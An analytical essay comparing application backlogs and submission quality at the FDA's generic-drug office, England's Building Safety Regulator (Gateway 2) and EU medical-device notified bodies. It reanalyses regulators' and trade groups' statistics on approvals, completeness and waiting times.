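Twice in two years, generic makers hurried to file before a rule changed. The first time, in 2012, they were trying to avoid a higher fee. An application filed on or after 1 October would cost $51,520, according to RAPS's *FDA Releases Generic Drug User Fee Schedule*. Applications already in the backlog would split a $50 million charge, which came to $17,434 for each of the 2,868 applications. FDA's *Backlog Fee* confirmed that an application received in September counted as backlog even if FDA hadn't yet accepted it for review, so filing a few days early saved about $34,000.

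FDA had invited companies to withdraw old applications before the fee took effect and expected many to do so, but the queue grew substantially instead, according to Citeline's *Backlog Backfire*. Filing before then did not mean a slower review, because applications filed in the next two years had no review deadlines either. The queue probably made the decision easier, since a company with an unfinished application could expect to have years to complete it, but the fee determined when companies rushed to file.

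The second rush was much bigger. New rules on stability testing, which shows how well a drug keeps over time, took effect on 20 June 2014, and companies sent 635 applications in the first 19 days of that month. About 370 of them arrived in the last four business days before the deadline, according to Lachman Consultants' *Holy Moly Buckle Up the Blip Turns Out to Be Mount Everest* (2014). Many FDA staff had predicted only about 350 for the whole rush.

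The FDA had planned for about 750 applications a year, but it received ten months' worth in under three weeks. The rush helps explain why 1,100 files were waiting for the completeness check that August. In this case, an outside deadline lengthened the queue and may also have made the files worse.

It is unclear whether the files really were worse. Lachman Consultants expected refusals to rise sharply, but FDA issued only 10 that August. FDA hadn't yet checked most of the files, so the low number is almost no evidence of their quality.

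### The industry's reply

Generic makers blamed the failures on FDA, which they said had never defined quality and sent full rejections when a question would have been enough. Drug Store News' *Backlog Generic Drug Applications FDA* quotes Pollock, a consultant to generic makers, as saying that the generics office "needs to change the way it reviews applications".

FDA had given some indication of what it wanted. A January 2014 notice listed dozens of common faults in six groups, as RAPS's *Regulators Ask* (2014) describes. Some were elementary, such as leaving out a completed application form. But companies couldn't learn from a list of common faults how much evidence was enough.

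GAO found support for the complaint. Four of the five applicants and three of the five trade associations knew of cases in which reviewers had treated similar files differently. In one case, two topical drugs relied on the same data, but only one reviewer asked for more. Under FDA's manual, reviewers should identify what is missing, where, why it matters and how to fix it. GAO examined two rejected files and found 32 places where the comments did not meet this standard.

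It also compared two files that had 31 and 32 faults midway through review. The company that got clear comments fixed every fault and won approval, while the company that got vague comments still had nine faults at the end. With only two files, the companies themselves could explain the difference, and a reviewer may find it easier to write clearly about a clear file.

A generic maker sometimes needs to know whether its product has the same ingredients in the same amounts as the original. Companies could ask FDA in advance, but according to Eglovitch, it answered only yes or no until a law passed in early 2026 required it to explain its answers.

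The industry's complaint that FDA rejected applications over small points is harder to judge. If most rejections had been of that kind, they should have become rare once FDA switched to sending questions. In fiscal 2025, FDA sent 5,352 questions, some about changes to drugs already on sale, and still rejected 1,281 applications. But the return rate fell 13 percentage points between 2014 and 2025, so the industry may have been right about a minority of the rejections.

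Companies also blamed changes to brand-name labels, which a generic's label must generally match. Some suspected that brand-name companies timed the changes to delay competitors, but FDA had never studied the timing. GAO found two files in which a recent label change was one of the reasons for rejection, and none in which it was the only reason.

### Telling the wait from the race

The effects of the wait and the race should be distinguishable, because the reward for filing first has existed since 1984 and didn't change when the queue got shorter. If the wait made applications worse, both first generics and ordinary generics should have improved after 2014. If the race made them worse, the gap between the two groups should have stayed about the same. GAO's data can't be used to test this because they begin in fiscal 2015. Grading applications from before and after 2014 against the same list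 of faults would avoid the problem of FDA's changed definition.

To separate the effect of the race from the difficulty of the product, one could compare companies that copied the same drug. A company that filed first and one that filed a year later faced the same scientific problems, but only the first was racing to file first. The second might have gained from guidance published in between, so the comparison would work best for drugs whose guidance didn't change. One could also split the first generics by whether there was a patent to challenge. If those with no patent also passed at about 6%, the race would explain little of the low pass rate.

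Unsolicited amendments are another possible sign that companies are filing unfinished applications. In July 2026, 73 of the 161 amendments to pending applications were unsolicited, and Lachman Consultants thought the number was rising slowly. Companies have little reason to file early just to hold a place when the wait is ten months, so either some are hurrying for another reason or they are changing their products and suppliers for ordinary business reasons. Sorting the amendments by whether the application was for a first generic would help show which explanation is right.

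The rush of June 2014 offers the clearest test of how hurrying affects a submission. Files that arrived in the last four days before the deadline faced the same testing rules as files from that March, and neither group had a promised decision date. FDA has the outcomes for both groups. If the June files needed many more review cycles, hurrying damages submissions, and regulators should be careful about setting deadlines that reward it.

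## High-rise buildings in England: who caused the delay?

Developers in England must get approval, called Gateway 2, from the Building Safety Regulator before they build a high-rise. They gain nothing by filing before a rival. The requirement dates only from October 2023, so the queue can be followed from the start. Within a year many developers were waiting well past the legal deadline, and in 2025 developers and the regulator each told Parliament who they thought was to blame.

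### What Gateway 2 replaced

The approval was a response to the fire at Grenfell Tower in June 2017, which killed 72 people in a London block with combustible cladding. Until then, developers could often choose who inspected their work, and they could settle important design details after construction had started. Judith Hackitt, who reviewed building regulation for the government after the fire, recommended a hard stop before construction, at which developers must show that their design complies. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022 to create the new regime, which also includes an earlier fire safety check at the planning stage (Gateway 1) and a final check before anyone moves in (Gateway 3).

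The regulator had 12 weeks to decide an application for a new building and 8 weeks for other work. It originally formed a new team for every application, usually a building inspector, a fire engineer and a structural engineer led by one of its own staff. It borrowed most of these specialists from councils, fire services and private firms. It also limited applicants' contact with them, because the Grenfell inquiry had criticised inspectors who behaved like consultants.

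### Two accounts of the same queue

The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) contains the regulator's case, made in September 2025 by Philip White, its chief inspector of buildings, and Chris Griffin-McTiernan, its deputy director of operations. They said that 40% of applications failed the completeness check, which looks only for documents the law requires, such as a fire strategy and a plan for controlling changes to the design. One applicant had written that the building complied and that the regulator needed to know nothing else. Another 30% of applications failed on technical grounds, usually after three or four rounds of questions.

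Many of the technical faults were serious ones that a developer shouldn't need guidance to spot. Griffin-McTiernan said that in the previous quarter about half of applications hadn't shown that the building met the rules on structure or fire. Some left out the calculations for the foundations. In several, the applicant's own computer model showed smoke flowing into the fire exits, and a few designs had flats without smoke detectors.

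Developers complained mostly about how much detail they had to provide. Matt Voyce of Quintain, which is building thousands of homes around Wembley Stadium, told the Lords committee in June 2025 that "we are guessing what information is required". His engineers had only been able to talk to the reviewers for about a month, and his application began to move once they could. Dan Hollas of Clarion, a large housing association, said that an application to replace fire doors had to include a map of the estate.

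Mark Reynolds, co-chair of the Construction Leadership Council, an industry body, told the committee in July that builders don't finish designing a structure, its cladding or its internal walls until they have hired the specialist subcontractors. Completing the design for Gateway 2 therefore meant paying for work much earlier than usual, with no assurance of approval.

The regulator's policy was not to advise applicants. In the Health and Safety Executive's *Building Control Authority*, a bulletin apparently from July 2024, when the regulator was part of that agency, it told them they did not even need to make contact after applying. Andy Roe, who became chair in 2025, admitted to the committee that October that applicants hadn't had enough guidance on how to apply successfully.

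Both accounts can be true because they mostly concern different faults. Anyone can look up which documents the law requires, so applicants bear most of the responsibility for the 40%. An unclear standard probably explains some of the 30%, but neither side gave a count showing how much.

### Where the weeks went

The regulator seems to have expected delays before it received any files. Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2026) records a Lords debate in June 2026 in which Lord John of Southwark recalled the regulator's representatives telling a conference in July 2023 that they would miss their target. This is one peer's memory of an event three years earlier, but the way the regulator organised its work makes it easy to believe.

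Griffin-McTiernan said that setting up a team took six weeks. The initial assessment needed only 40 hours of work but sometimes took more than eight weeks, because the specialists had other employers and other cases. Together, these two steps could take 14 weeks. Reviewers then asked questions. White said applicants took two or three weeks to answer each round, and reviewers took another two or three to read the answers. With two to four rounds per application, this added 8 to 24 weeks.

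The total of 22 to 38 weeks is not far below the median of 43 weeks that Roe reported in October 2025. The completeness check could account for the difference, since it took 16 or 17 weeks at its slowest, in 2024.

On these figures, even a faultless application for a new building would often have missed the deadline, and faults roughly doubled the delay. Griffin-McTiernan knew of one application, for work on an existing building, that raised no questions from the regulator and was decided in just under nine weeks, close to the eight-week limit. He could think of few others like it among about 1,000 cases.

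The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025) also gives counts of what was holding up the regulator's 91 oldest applications for new buildings. Some applications had more than one obstacle.

| What was holding up the case | Number |
|---|---|
| Building inspector | 27 |
| Applicant | 11 |
| Structural engineer | 10 |
| Legally required fire consultation | 9 |
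| Fire engineer | 8 |
| Expert in smoke and airflow modelling | 5 |
| Fire inspector | 2 |
| The regulator itself | 2 |
| Nothing | 25 |

Applicants accounted for 11 of the 74 obstacles (15%). This is the most direct evidence of who was causing the delay, and the regulator had no obvious reason to understate the applicants' share. But the count covers a single date, after reviewers had already spent months asking these applicants for missing information, so an inspector counted as holding up a case may have been reading the applicant's fourth attempt.

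Inspectors were scarce. Only those in the highest class could work on these applications, and Roe put the number available nationally at about 450. The regulator had planned for fewer and better applications. When the two private firms stopped overseeing building work in early 2024, the regulator also took over about 50 buildings that were finished or under construction, without any of the firms' assessments.

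The wait then created more work. The regulator expected staff to spend 79% of their time on applications, which it could charge for, and the same staff also spent time on letters from applicants asking for news. A queue can grow this way even if the quality of applications doesn't fall.

### Did applicants file worse because of the wait?

The testimony contains little evidence that slow approvals led builders to submit unfinished designs. Builders said the designs were unfinished because they hadn't yet hired the subcontractors. In April 2026 the Building Safety Regulator was still warning applicants who wanted to replace cladding not to promise that a subcontractor would supply the details later. Voyce did say that developers had to spend more on design without knowing when, or whether, they would get approval. That could lead a developer to submit a less detailed application, but Voyce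 was worried about projects stalling.

Changes in the speed of the completeness check offer a better test. When the check took 16 weeks, an applicant could submit an incomplete file to hold a place in the queue and add the missing documents while waiting. By September 2025 the check took less than a week, so applicants had nothing to gain from doing this. Yet Griffin-McTiernan said the failure rate had stayed at about 40%, varying by only a couple of points from month to month. Carelessness or ignorance of the rules explains that better than place-holding does, though he didn't say how far back the monthly figures went.

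Gateway 1 shows that a punctual reviewer can still receive poor applications. The regulator now answers almost all Gateway 1 applications on time. It objected to or commented on 57% or 58% of them when the service was new, and 17% four years later. Gateway 1 is a simpler check than Gateway 2, so applicants will probably take at least as long to learn what Gateway 2 requires.

Applicants have filed early to beat changes in the rules. Many hurried to apply under the old system before October 2023, which left the regulator with little to do for its first six months. The levy then caused the rush of September 2026. According to West Northamptonshire Council's *Building Safety Levy*, an application sent before 1 October avoids the charge even if the developer changes it later. This rewards developers for sending unfinished designs, however long the queue is.

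There is even less evidence of developers shrinking buildings to stay below the 18-metre limit. Reynolds said his company was considering making a high-rise scheme in Stevenage much smaller, with about 100 fewer homes. He mentioned it while explaining how delay raises interest and construction costs, and he didn't say whether the smaller building would avoid review.

### The Lords report and the government's reply

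The committee reported on 11 December 2025 and the government replied on 11 February 2026, according to UK Parliament's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2025). Baroness Taylor, who chaired the inquiry, summarised the findings in the June debate. She said the regulator had caused widespread delays, and that it was unreasonable to expect applicants to meet a standard without knowing how reviewers would assess it. But she also said that basic errors on fire and structure did "not reflect well on the construction industry". The committee also thought the regulator had overcorrected for the old system by demanding so much of the design before construction.

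HBD's *Lords call for changes to Building Safety Regulator approvals* reported that members had heard that different teams reached contradictory decisions on identical designs. White told them that he had asked developers for examples and received very few. Roe later conceded part of the point, saying engineers often disagreed with one another and that this was lengthening reviews.

Several recommendations aimed to make better use of scarce reviewers. Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025) lists two of them, which were to give similar buildings by the same developer to the same team, and to take small jobs such as bathroom renovations out of the process or simplify their approval. The recommendation on small jobs could matter a great deal, because by November 2026 work inside existing buildings made up 1,116 of the 1,687 applications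 waiting for a Gateway 2 decision.

The government moved the regulator into a separate body shortly before replying. By June it had also provided £70 million to ease the shortage of inspectors and other specialists, and was consulting on lighter rules for work inside flats. It has since published its response on how to classify work in existing towers, according to FIA's *Government Sets Out Next Phase of Building Safety Reforms*.

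The committee also wanted the government to wait until the regulator's decisions were on time before merging it into a single body for the whole construction industry, according to Westminster Brief's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)*. That could take a long time, because Roe told peers that 15 to 18 weeks might be achievable and that rushing large schemes through in 12 would help nobody.

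### How the approval rate rose from 32% to 92%

The Building Safety Regulator began publishing monthly figures in October 2025, and its approval rate almost tripled between January and November 2026. The table starts with its *Building control approval application data November 2025 to January 2026* (2026). Some later figures come from CIBSE Journal's *Building Safety Gateway applications surge ahead of levy deadline* and BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

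| 12 weeks to | Decisions | Approved | Median weeks to approve a new building | Applications waiting | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Jan 2026 | 698 | 32% | 13 in new unit, 37 for old cases | 1,159 | 42 specialists in new unit |
| 25 Feb | 366 | 49% | 18 in new unit, 39 for old cases | 1,212 | 46 specialists in new unit |
| 1 May | 323 | 71% | 22 | – | – |
| 30 May | 358 | 75% | 22 | – | – |
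| 28 June | 368 | 77% | – | 1,505 | 152 internal, 493 outside |
| 1 Aug | 349 | 82% | 22 | 1,547 | 177 internal, 508 outside |
| 31 Aug | 340 | 84% | 22 | 1,654 | – |
| 5 Oct | 378 | 87% | – | – | – |
| 1 Nov | 403 | 92% | 20 | 1,687 | – |

Much of the early rise came from a change in how the Building Safety Regulator counted decisions. In January, it counted every file it had closed, of which 39% were invalid, 13% withdrawn, 15% rejected and 32% approved. In its February figures, it left out the invalid files after feedback from stakeholders, to show more clearly how applications were progressing.

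The two sets of figures can be put on the same basis because the regulator kept publishing a weekly count of closed files. The weekly counts add up to 698 in the January figures and 639 in the February ones, so the old "decisions" are the same as the new "closed applications".

| | To 23 January | To 25 February |
|---|---|---|
| All files closed | 698 | 639 |
| Invalid files | 272 | 273 |
| Approval rate as published | 32% | 49% |
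| Approved, as a share of all files closed | 32% | 28% to 36% |
| Approved, as a share of files approved or rejected | 68% | 74% |

The February column shows a range because the published outcomes add up to only 87%. The regulator approved 28% of everything it closed if it approved none of the missing files, and 36% if it approved all of them. Either way, the new method caused most or all of the rise from 32% to 49%.

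In the spring, the published approval rate was still much higher than the share of closed applications that were approved. The Building Safety Regulator reported approving 71% of 323 applications in the 12 weeks to 1 May. In London alone it closed 383, but it counted only about 200 of those as decisions. If London's approval rate matched the national one, the regulator approved about 37% of the applications it closed there. That was about 5 points above the comparable winter figure of 32%, while the published rate had risen by 39 points.

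In the 12 weeks to 28 June, at most about 43% of files were approved. There were 284 approvals out of 368 decisions, and another 299 files for internal works were invalid or withdrawn.

Officials have treated approval rates from before and after the change as comparable. Roe told peers that approvals had risen from 30% to more than 75%, but the 30% fits a count that includes invalid files. In November 2026 the Building Safety Regulator compared its latest results with a rate of 32% for November 2025, but it had reported 73% in its November 2025 release.

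Even with invalid and withdrawn files excluded throughout, the approval rate has risen from 68% to 92% since the winter. The number of approvals, which doesn't depend on what the regulator counts as a decision, has risen from about 223 in 12 weeks to 370.

The figures for waiting times also need careful reading. In October 2025 the regulator said that its new in-house team for new buildings was meeting the 12-week limit, but the team had finished only six cases by then. The team's median time to approval rose from 13 weeks in January to 18 in February and 22 in May, because the slow cases took longer to show up in the figures. The backlog of old applications for new buildings fell from 60 to 3 by late February, partly because the regulator had moved 18 difficult ones into a new category.

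The queue grew by 46% between January and November. In the latest 12 weeks, the regulator received 470 applications for work inside existing buildings and decided 218.

### What else changed

Approvals rose while the regulator was changing much of how it worked. Recruitment that began in 2024 had already raised its output from about 50 decisions a month to 209 in August 2025. That month it began sending applications for new buildings to its in-house Innovation Unit, which eliminated the six weeks spent assembling reviewers. In September it began sending batches of cases to engineering firms, which typically returned assessments in about four weeks.

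Guidance written with the industry appeared over the same period, followed by account managers for applicants and weekly meetings with developers. A separate plan for replacing unsafe cladding started in April 2026. The regulator also used approval "with requirements", the route for applications with minor gaps, more often.

By 28 June 2026 the Building Safety Regulator had 152 of its own staff and 493 outside specialists working on applications. The total of 645 is not a count of full-time reviewers. The increase in reviewing capacity is unknown, because only 64 of the outside specialists worked inside the regulator's own units and it had used outside specialists from the beginning.

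For new buildings, the median wait fell from 43 weeks to 22 in a year, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026), and approvals rose too. But approval rates also rose where waits barely changed, so a shorter wait can't have been the main reason for those gains. For work inside existing buildings, the approval rate went from 73% to 91% between June and November, while the wait went from 28 weeks to 30. For cladding replacement, the approval rate, excluding invalid and withdrawn files, rose from 59% to 93% between January and November, while the median time to approval fell only from 34 weeks to 32.

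Guidance is a more likely explanation, but it worked slowly at best. In the winter of 2025–26, 56% of the files that the Innovation Unit closed had failed the completeness check, although the industry guidance had been available for months. Contact with reviewers after filing may have done more. A reviewer who phones about a missing calculation can approve a file that would earlier have failed, even if the files applicants send have not improved.

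Reviewers may also have become more lenient. Roe denied that the regulator had "gone soft" and said that it had helped raise standards. Outcomes at Gateway 3 would help show whether they have, because inspectors there compare the finished building with the rules. As of November 2026, no new building approved through the ordinary Gateway 2 process had reached that stage.

### Refusing or negotiating

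White told the Lords that the regulator could have met its deadlines far more often by rejecting poor applications. "We could have rejected them", he said, but staff preferred to go back for more information, sometimes four times, so that the work could go ahead. He didn't say that this had delayed other applicants, but it must have done so to some extent, because the same few inspectors were reading everyone's files. In January 2026 the regulator said that its remaining old cases "continue to use significant BSR resources", and that it would reject those unlikely to win approval within a month or two.

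The time a refusal saves depends on when it comes. Suppose a full assessment takes 40 hours, as Griffin-McTiernan said, and each round of questions takes another 10 hours, an invented figure.

| What the regulator does with a faulty file | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|
| Assesses it, then asks three rounds of questions | 70 |
| Assesses it, rejects it, and assesses the corrected file from scratch | 80 |
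| Spots the fault in 5 hours, rejects it, and assesses the corrected file | 45 |

Rejecting a file after a full assessment saves no time if the applicant resubmits and a new team has to start again. The weeks spent fixing the file would no longer count toward the regulator's processing time, so the regulator would meet its deadlines more often even if nobody got an approval sooner. Refusing a file early saves a lot of time, and the completeness check now rejects files with missing documents within a week. Roe said that the regulator used to declare some files invalid only after six months.

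Negotiation got buildings approved. The regulator closed 52 old applications for new buildings in the 12 weeks to 23 January and approved 87% of them, after a median of 37 weeks. But by late February it had decided 19 cladding cases from the bundles sent to engineering firms, in a median of 9 weeks, and rejected 84% of them. The regulator pointed out that rejections tend to come early, so the first results from any new process will overstate the rejection rate. Even so, each rejection left residents living with the old cladding for longer.

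The regulator now mixes the two approaches. To handle the rush before the levy, it tightened the completeness check and warned that it would reject clearly substandard applications that applicants couldn't fix. It could use its invoices to check whether this is the right balance. Griffin-McTiernan said the regulator charges applicants for every minute it spends on a file, so it should be able to compare the reviewer hours spent on files that needed four rounds of questions with the hours spent on files that needed none.

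## Medical devices in Europe: did files improve once reviewers had spare capacity?

England's building regulator still receives more applications than it can decide, but Europe's medical-device reviewers went from a severe staff shortage to complaining of too little work within about three years. If reviewers' overload causes poor files, because they decide slowly or have no time to advise applicants, files should have improved once the overload ended.

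These reviewers are the notified bodies, which charge manufacturers for assessing their devices. Many are private companies. Well-known examples are the British group BSI and the German group TÜV SÜD.

### From shortage to layoffs

The EU's 2017 regulation replaced older directives and required manufacturers to get new certificates for devices already on sale. Notified bodies had to be designated again before they could issue these certificates. *Notified bodies concerned with lack of MDR/IVDR applications as deadlines approach* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports 18 designated bodies in 2020 and 42 in 2023. About 25,000 certificates under the old rules were still valid in April 2022.

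Team-NB (2023), the notified bodies' trade association, estimated from its members' output that the 38 bodies then designated could issue about 3,200 new certificates a year. At that rate, replacing 25,000 old certificates would have taken almost eight years, but most of them were due to expire by the end of 2024. The bodies wanted more staff but had to compete with manufacturers and consultancies for them.

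Team-NB (2024) reports that its members had received 14,539 applications under the new regulation and issued 4,873 certificates by the end of 2023. The difference between these numbers is a poor measure of the backlog, because one application can lead to several certificates and some files had been sent back to the manufacturer. The figures also leave out notified bodies that don't belong to Team-NB. The Austrian National Public Health Institute, which surveys every notified body for the European Commission, counted 19,368 applications by the same date.

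In 2023 the EU extended the time older devices could stay on sale to the end of 2027 or 2028, if their manufacturers met certain conditions. Some manufacturers then put their applications on hold, and by May 2024 Team-NB was reporting that some reviewers lacked work. Its members still increased their internal assessment staff by 26% in 2024, according to Team-NB (2025). In 2025 they cut those staff by 8%, from 3,631 full-time posts to 3,358, and contractors by 21%, from 937 to 741. Team-NB (2026) said its members had been forced into layoffs and still had too many reviewers.

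The Commission's survey doesn't show these cuts. In December 2025 the Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 3,765 internal assessment staff, 4% more than in June and 7% more than in October 2024. The number of contractors had fallen by 11% since June but was still slightly above its October 2024 level.

The two surveys' totals for assessment staff, including contractors, differed by about 50 people in late 2024 and by about 800 a year later. The surveys cover different bodies, but the dozen or so outside Team-NB can hardly have hired enough people to explain the change, so the surveys probably also define or count staff differently. This makes the layoffs less certain than they appear from Team-NB's percentages. The bodies do seem to have spare capacity, since 48 of the 52 that certify medical devices were accepting new clients in December 2025.

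### Was the fall from 75% to 65% real?

Team-NB said that 65% of the device files submitted in 2025 lacked at least half the required information, compared with about 75% in its 2023 survey. But the original surveys counted notified bodies rather than files. In the release on its 2022 survey, Team-NB wrote that 80% of the notified bodies that checked files for completeness found them missing half of what they needed, and it labelled the chart "% of NBs". A year later it put the new results in the same chart but described them as a percentage of submitted files.

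| Survey year | Team-NB's description | Share in the two lowest bands | Share in the lowest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 78% | 57% |
| 2022 | 80% of notified bodies | 80% | 36% |
| 2023 | 75% of files | 77% | 33% |
| 2024 | 75% of files | 75% | 36% |
| 2025 | 65% of files | 64% | 23% |

Most of these percentages are shares of bodies, not of files. The unrounded numbers behind the charts for 2021, 2022 and 2024 are exact fractions of 23, 25 and 36 bodies, so the "75% of files" in 2024 was 27 bodies out of 36. Team-NB also said in 2026 that 42% of files for laboratory tests lacked three quarters of the required information, but that figure was five bodies out of twelve.

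The figure of 27 bodies out of 36 counts each body equally, however many files it handles. Of the 41 bodies in Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), two had issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules and 33 had issued fewer than 300. One large body could receive more files than a dozen small ones, so those 27 might have handled far more or far less than 75% of the files.

The 2025 device percentages don't match any whole number of bodies out of 41. Team-NB may have averaged each body's own breakdown of its files that year. If so, the two figures in the drop from 75% to 65% were calculated differently. The respondents also changed, from 35 members in 2023, not all of which checked completeness, to 41 in 2025.

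The phrase "missing half of the needed information" is doubtful too. The Commission's survey uses the same four bands, but for the share of submissions that a notified body could accept without asking for more. Team-NB cites that survey as agreeing with its own, and misquotes it in the same way. It says that 23% of submissions were more than half complete, when 10 of 43 bodies, or 23%, had found more than half of their submissions complete. If Team-NB's members were answering the same question, a file lacking one test report counted as incomplete, just as a file lacking half its contents did.

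### What the Commission's surveys show

The Commission's surveys are a better guide because nearly all the bodies answered and the wording stayed the same. The last column below is a rough average, calculated as if each body's true figure were in the middle of its band.

| Survey | Bodies answering | Found under 25% of files complete | Found over half complete | Rough average complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
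| October 2022 | 32 | 47% | 31% | 38% |
| March 2023 | 38 | 55% | 13% | 29% |
| June 2023 | 38 | 47% | 21% | 34% |
| October 2023 | 39 | 33% | 26% | 39% |
| February 2024 | 43 | 40% | 23% | 35% |
| June 2024 | 49 | 47% | 22% | 33% |
| October 2024 | 50 | 44% | 26% | 35% |
| February 2025 | 50 | 44% | 30% | 35% |
| June 2025 | 50 | 28% | 38% | 41% |
| October 2025 | 51 | 29% | 27% | 38% |
| February 2026 | 52 | 29% | 27% | 38% |

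By this measure, files were no more complete in February 2026 than in October 2022, when the bodies were short of staff. Between February 2024 and February 2026, the share of bodies that found half or fewer of their files complete fell only from 77% to 73%, a difference of about two bodies.

The clearest improvement is among the notified bodies with the lowest share of complete files. In June 2024 nearly half the bodies judged fewer than 25% of their files complete. That share of bodies dropped to 28% a year later and has stayed there. The number of bodies answering stayed at 50 while most of the drop occurred, so newcomers probably didn't cause it. Team-NB's lowest band also shrank in 2025. The weakest applicants, or the bodies with the weakest applicants, seem to have improved.

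Some of the changes in the table don't reflect real changes in the files. In June 2025, 19 bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that over half of their files were complete, but only 14 said so in October. The question covers a body's work since its designation, and a true average over several years could hardly change so much in four months. Some bodies must have revised their estimates on little new evidence.

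The published refusal figures are inconsistent. In *Experts*, Al-Faruque (2024) reported 620 refusals out of 26,185 applications by June 2024. Notified bodies listed 1,141 reasons for refusal, of which 55% were that the device was outside the body's remit and 16% that the application was incomplete. "Outside the remit" alone appeared 630 times, more than the total number of refusals. In later surveys, the Austrian National Public Health Institute gave the June 2024 total as 573, 576 and 834.

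Even so, the reasons for refusal give some idea of how the shortage eased. By October 2022 the bodies had refused 61 of 232 applications because they lacked resources, almost as many as they had refused for being outside their remit. By February 2026 they gave lack of resources as the reason only 30 times, although applications had roughly quadrupled. These are running totals, which shouldn't fall, so some bodies must have changed their answers, but lack of resources had clearly become a minor reason.

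Incomplete applications account for few refusals partly because a notified body can accept an application and sign an agreement before the manufacturer sends the full technical file. By the time the body checks that file for completeness, the manufacturer is already a client.

### The rush before the 2024 cut-off dates

To keep an older device on sale during the extra years, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by 26 September. Applications bunched before the first deadline, and manufacturers signed unusually many agreements before both.

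| Four months to the end of | New applications | New agreements | Bodies finding under 25% of files complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2,763 | 1,271 | 17 of 43 |
| June 2024 | 5,793 | 3,039 | 23 of 49 |
| October 2024 | 2,015 | 2,366 | 22 of 50 |

Applications doubled in the spring and then fell below their winter rate. A queue can't explain that pattern, since some reviewers were already idle. The incentive came from the rules, as it does when generic-drug makers race to file first.

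Completeness may have fallen slightly during the rush, but the evidence is weak. Although the number of bodies in the lowest band rose from 17 in February to 23 in June, six more bodies answered in June, and they would account for the entire increase if all six were in that band. New bodies might well be there, because they attract first-time clients or check strictly while learning the job.

The survey was also too early to catch most of the rushed files. Graeme Tunbridge, a senior vice president at BSI, told Al-Faruque that manufacturers were signing agreements but holding back their technical documentation until much closer to the new deadlines. They had already sent the application that the law required, so they could finish the rest later. They were reserving places because of a legal cut-off rather than a long wait. If those files were badly rushed, completeness should have dropped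 as they arrived over the next year. It rose instead, though many of the files still hadn't arrived by then.

### Where the 13 to 18 months go

There is no sign that certificates were generally issued faster once reviewers had spare capacity. In October 2024, 56% of notified bodies typically took 13 to 18 months after signing an agreement to issue a certificate covering both a manufacturer's quality system and its product, and another 38% took longer. In February 2026, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found 51% taking 13 to 18 months and 41% taking longer. The two groups differ a little because more bodies had issued such certificates by then.

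The manufacturer has the file for much of this time. In October 2024, notified bodies estimated that, on average, manufacturers spent 56% of the time revising documents and reviewers spent 44% checking them. They gave the same split in June 2025. For a certificate that takes 13 to 18 months, that is roughly 7 to 10 months with the manufacturer and 6 to 8 with the notified body. The estimates varied widely, with the manufacturer's share ranging from 30% to 80% in 2024. They come only from the reviewers, who may count time spent answering an unnecessary question as the manufacturer's delay.

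In December 2025, 48 of 52 bodies said that manufacturers had also asked to postpone sending technical files. Of those 48, 20 said this affected more than half of their files, up from 14 of 44 in June. All but two said it disrupted their schedules. Gert Bos, who heads the consultancy Qserve, called it "massive procrastination".

It makes sense for a manufacturer to postpone its file if its older device is still on sale. It earns the same revenue while it waits, and finishing early only brings forward the cost of new tests and fees. If its extended deadline is December 2028 and the review takes 18 months, it could submit the file in mid-2027 and still be on time. A company with a new device loses sales every month it waits, so it has a strong reason to finish.

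Comparing those two groups would be a much better test than the overall completeness rate. Tunbridge suggested comparing how long each takes to get a certificate. If new devices also came with more complete files, the low completeness of the rest would probably reflect manufacturers' lack of urgency. If both groups' files were equally incomplete, ignorance of the requirements or unclear rules would be more likely.

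Reviewers may also have used little of their spare working time to advise manufacturers. Before its 2022 survey, Team-NB published guidance on preparing files, and it was surprised that the results got worse. By May 2026 its general training sessions on device files had reached 444 organisations, while notified bodies had more than 13,000 manufacturers as clients. Tunbridge hoped for more support from EU authorities for discussions with manufacturers before assessment, which suggests that notified bodies didn't feel free to use idle staff for these discussions.

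### The manufacturers' side

Team-NB represents the reviewers, who supplied every completeness figure above. Manufacturers tend to describe cost and unclear rules as the problem in those years. Citeline's *Extensive EU Medtech Regulatory Survey Reveals Scale Of MDR Hurdles* describes a survey by MedTech Europe, the largest trade association for European device companies. Half of the companies were giving the EU lower priority for product launches. More than 85% of over 500,000 devices certified under the old directives still had no certificate under the new regulation.

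More recently, the consultancy EY found in a study for the Commission that more than half of device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules, according to *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026). This could affect the completeness figures, because a company planning to drop a product in 2027 would still have gained by applying before the 2024 cut-off. It could keep selling the product in the meantime and would have little reason to complete the file.

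Trade associations have an interest in making the rules look unworkable, but some reviewers agree with part of the complaint. Sabina Hoekstra-van den Bosch of TÜV SÜD told Al-Faruque that, despite the large amount of published guidance, the rules lacked clear, binding interpretations on questions such as how to classify devices and when a manufacturer can skip the usual clinical data. Extra reviewers wouldn't stop a manufacturer from wrongly believing that its device is exempt from clinical data and submitting a file that looks complete to the manufacturer but badly incomplete to the reviewer.

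Tunbridge said the main challenge was to get all the notified bodies to work consistently, so that manufacturers had similar experiences with each. This implies that the bodies' demands differed. In principle, manufacturers can choose another body, but they can't easily compare how strict each one is before signing with one.

Cost matters most to small companies. About 90% of notified bodies' medical-device clients in December 2025 were small or medium-sized, and nearly a fifth of those whose size was known had fewer than ten employees. Such a company may have nobody who has prepared a file under the new rules. Notified bodies have listed cost among the miscellaneous reasons for refusing applications.

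### Waiting for the rules to change

In October 2024 the European Parliament called for an urgent revision of the regulations. A later proposal would require notified bodies to give micro and small manufacturers large fee discounts. Team-NB objects that about half of the eligible companies are outside the EU.

A manufacturer that expects lower fees or lighter requirements has a reason to wait, especially if its older device can stay on sale until 2027 or 2028. Team-NB said in May 2026 that submissions were still falling and that it expected the decline to continue until the vote on the revision. Its members added about 5,000 applications to their running total in 2025, compared with about 6,400 in 2024.

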